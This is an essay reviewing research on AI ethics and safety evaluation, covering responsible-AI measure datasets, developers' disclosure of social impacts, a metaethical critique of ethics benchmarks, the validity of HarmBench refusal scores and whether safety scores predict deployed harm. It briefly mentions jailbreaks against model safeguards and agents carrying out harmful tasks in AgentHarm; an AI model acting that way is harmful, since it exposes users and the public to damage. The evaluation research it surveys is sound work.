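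A measure labelled "responsibility" may have little to do with who is accountable for a system. *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025) lists two statistical distances under both responsibility and non-maleficence. Both came from a paper on detecting drift, which happens when the data a working system receives stop resembling the data its developers used. Suppose 20% of the pictures used to develop a wildlife app showed animals at night, and the share among users' pictures rises to 60%. The total variation distance, one of the two measures, would be 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A responsible developer would want to know that, but the number doesn't show whether anyone has the job of acting on it. Peer-reviewed research can therefore change what a principle is about, as Promptfoo's "responsible" list does.

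Rismani and colleagues also examined how each measure relates to harm, tracing a chain from an attribute of the system (how a model distributes loan approvals) to a hazard (one group gets fewer approvals) to a harm (people in that group lose the chance to buy a home). Only 213 of the 791 measures had an explicit criterion for judging the result. They found no case in which researchers had followed a measurement of one component through to harm that users experienced.

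The collection stops in 2023 and mostly covers systems built for one purpose, so it misses many newer tests for chatbots and agents. But it shows that measures for accountability were scarce well before those tests appeared.

### What developers and outsiders report

A measure is of little use to the public if nobody reports the result. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outside evaluators. The study scored the detail on seven subjects from 0 (no mention) to 3 (a result that a reader could properly understand). The subjects were bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data or moderate content.

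Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the method Reuel and colleagues used. They searched for outside studies by subject, so any study they included on bias, for example, had something to say about it, whereas a developer's report that ignored bias scored 0. The developers' average is still informative because it is below 1, the score for a vague remark such as "we check for bias".

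Sensitive content was the best-covered subject overall. Developers' employees said in interviews that companies worry about their reputations, and that offensive output threatens a reputation more obviously than unequal performance does. This may be one reason automated tests of fairness so often check for insults.

Developers' reporting on bias and the environment has become less detailed over time. One interviewee said bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. But the decline has been uneven. The average score for bias was 0.32 for models released in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 for those released in the third.

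Only 8% of developers' reports covered working conditions, and outside evaluators hardly covered them either. Only developers can report reliably on matters such as a content moderator's pay. One interviewee said companies often run evaluations only if doing so helps sell the product, affects business results or is required by regulation.

Reuel and colleagues scored how much organisations disclosed, not the quality of their tests, so a developer could get a 3 for describing a poor test thoroughly. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had contributed to models or evaluations in the study.

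### The case against any ethics benchmark

Reviewers of these tests generally think better ones are possible. But LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that no benchmark could measure how ethical an AI system is.

Their main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Some researchers have proposed using such dilemmas to test machines. If most players would sacrifice one passenger to save five pedestrians, a car that does the same would get a high score.

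LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the score would measure agreement with the players. People's stated preferences don't establish what a car ought to do. Philosophers also designed such dilemmas to expose conflicts between moral theories and intuitions, so they don't come with correct answers to score against.

LaCroix and Luccioni argue more generally that because a benchmark needs correct answers, a benchmark of ethics assumes that moral questions have correct answers and that the benchmark's makers know them. Moral realists believe that there are moral facts, but some philosophers think that moral statements express attitudes, and others think that they are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't take a side, but they object to AI researchers assuming realism without noticing.

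They consider the possible reply that software can learn to recognise pictures of unicorns even though unicorns don't exist. But those pictures can be labelled accurately because people agree on what a unicorn looks like, and there is no similar agreement about what is right.

Finally, they argue that an ethics benchmark would fail even if moral facts existed, because the world contains too many rare situations to test. A medical robot could kill someone in an unfamiliar situation, whereas a chess program can only lose a game.

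LaCroix and Luccioni would rather ask whether a system is aligned with particular values, and require researchers to state which values and whose. Pedestrians might want the car to save the most lives, while buyers might prefer one that always protects the passenger. A manufacturer that advertised its car as "ethical" could hide which of these it had chosen.

The argument is convincing against claims that a model is "92% ethical", but much weaker against narrower claims. New York's impact ratio doesn't depend on moral facts, because it only compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. The point about rare situations is also a stronger objection to certifying a system as safe than to estimating how often it fails. A random sample of real conversations can provide an upper limit on the overall failure rate without covering every situation, although it may easily miss a rare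 disaster.

Talking about values doesn't remove the need to measure. If a landlord and a tenants' association want different things from a housing chatbot, writing down both sets of values would make the disagreement clear. Someone would still have to test which set the chatbot follows, and that test could narrow or replace a value as easily as it could a principle.

### Testing whether a test is valid

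Other researchers use data to check whether benchmarks are valid. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a suite of five datasets that gives each model one overall score. Four of the datasets seem to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Three of those have become too easy, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%, so of the four, only HarmBench still separates the models well.

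The version of HarmBench that Stewart and colleagues analysed had 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests placed in a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A model that failed only the copyright items would score 298 out of 398, or about 75%. A model that failed 100 of the direct requests and passed everything else would get the same score, even though its failures would be a problem for nearly everyone rather than mainly for publishers.

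Real models might not differ this much, so Stewart and colleagues tested whether one general tendency to refuse could explain the results of 81 models. They hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest, first assuming that each model had a single refusal ability and then that it had a separate ability for each of three kinds of item. The best single-ability method typically gave about a 72% probability to what the model had done, and the three-ability method gave about 77%. HarmBench therefore seems to combine several tendencies in one score, at least for these models.

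Desai and colleagues studied 39 safety benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same concept often ranked models quite differently. This doesn't prove that any of the benchmarks is invalid, because two teams may have had different but equally reasonable ideas of "bias". But a company that reports only one bias benchmark may get a good result that another benchmark would not confirm.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tried to separate models' abilities from their size. Kearns, who also worked on the Bean review, used results from 4,395 models on 19 tasks involving logic, language and common sense. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the scores shared. This factor largely reflected model size, though it looked like general ability.

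Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence the scores, with some random error. In this model, a single factor no longer dominated. To check the method, Kearns hid one task at a time and predicted its results. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.64$). The method might also be used for tests of safety or fairness, but the thesis covers only capabilities.

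These researchers don't all mean the same thing by a valid test. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) distinguishes three accounts of validity from the philosophy of psychology. The table applies these accounts and LaCroix and Luccioni's position to a test of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests.

| Position | What would make the test sound |
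|---|---|
| Network account: a quality is defined by its relations to other qualities | The scores are related to other measures as a theory predicts. They might rise with resistance to attacks, for example, but not with skill at maths. |
| Inferential account: validity belongs to a use of a score | There is evidence for each step from the score to a decision, such as letting the chatbot talk to children. |
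| Causal account, which Stewart and colleagues use | A tendency to refuse harmful requests really exists, and a change in it changes the scores. |
| LaCroix and Luccioni | The testers say whose idea of harm they used and don't call the result "ethical". |

A test could meet the first three standards and fail the fourth if its owner presented a reliable measure of refusals as a measure of morality. In practice, though, the statistical and philosophical critics of HarmBench might ask for the same change. LaCroix and Luccioni would ask who decided to group copying song lyrics with making weapons, and Stewart and colleagues' results suggest that the two need separate scores.

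### Whether scores predict behaviour in use

There is little evidence on whether AI systems with better safety or ethics scores do less harm once deployed. The available 2026 studies compare safety tests with other tests or change the conditions of a test. None of them followed deployed systems to find out.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) comes closest, because it compares benchmarks for AI agents with outside criteria. The strongest correlation was between AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It was 0.72 across 19 models, but the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, so the true correlation could be weak or almost perfect. Resistance to jailbreaks is itself a test result, and only a stand-in for real harm.

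The same study found a fault in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of agents' actions and decide which are unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record, so its recall would be perfect, and its precision would equal $p$, the share of records that really are unsafe. Its score would be

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

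A program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690 on R-Judge, which implies that about 53% of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models scored lower. A buyer who chose by F1 could therefore pick this program over a model that assesses each record.

A model's score can also change with the software around it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports tests of models inside scaffolds, the software that divides up a job and passes the pieces to a model. One simple scaffold raised the failure rate by about 7 percentage points compared with sending the same questions directly. Some of those failures may come from the benchmark's format, since a scaffold can separate a multiple-choice question from its instructions. Either way, the bare model's score would be a poor guide to how a product using the scaffold would perform.

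*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes weighting failure rates by how often each kind of request occurs in real use. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 1% of requests about self-harm and 1% of requests about nerve agents. If it gets 20,000 of the first and 10 of the second each day, it will fail about 200 times a day on self-harm and once every 10 days on nerve agents. These counts are more informative than two identical scores, but they leave out how bad each failure would be. They are also accurate only if the 1% rate holds outside the test, which nobody has established.

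Some benchmark developers share these doubts. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), one developer of safety benchmarks said that companies often publish them "as a part of PR campaign", and another worried that the benchmarks give model developers a false sense of safety.

A better study would take, say, 30 deployed chatbots with published scores, randomly sample their conversations over a year, and have people who don't know the scores look for harm. The companies would have to share private logs, and finding the worst failures would require enormous samples. If a chatbot causes serious harm in one conversation in a million, researchers would have to check about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.
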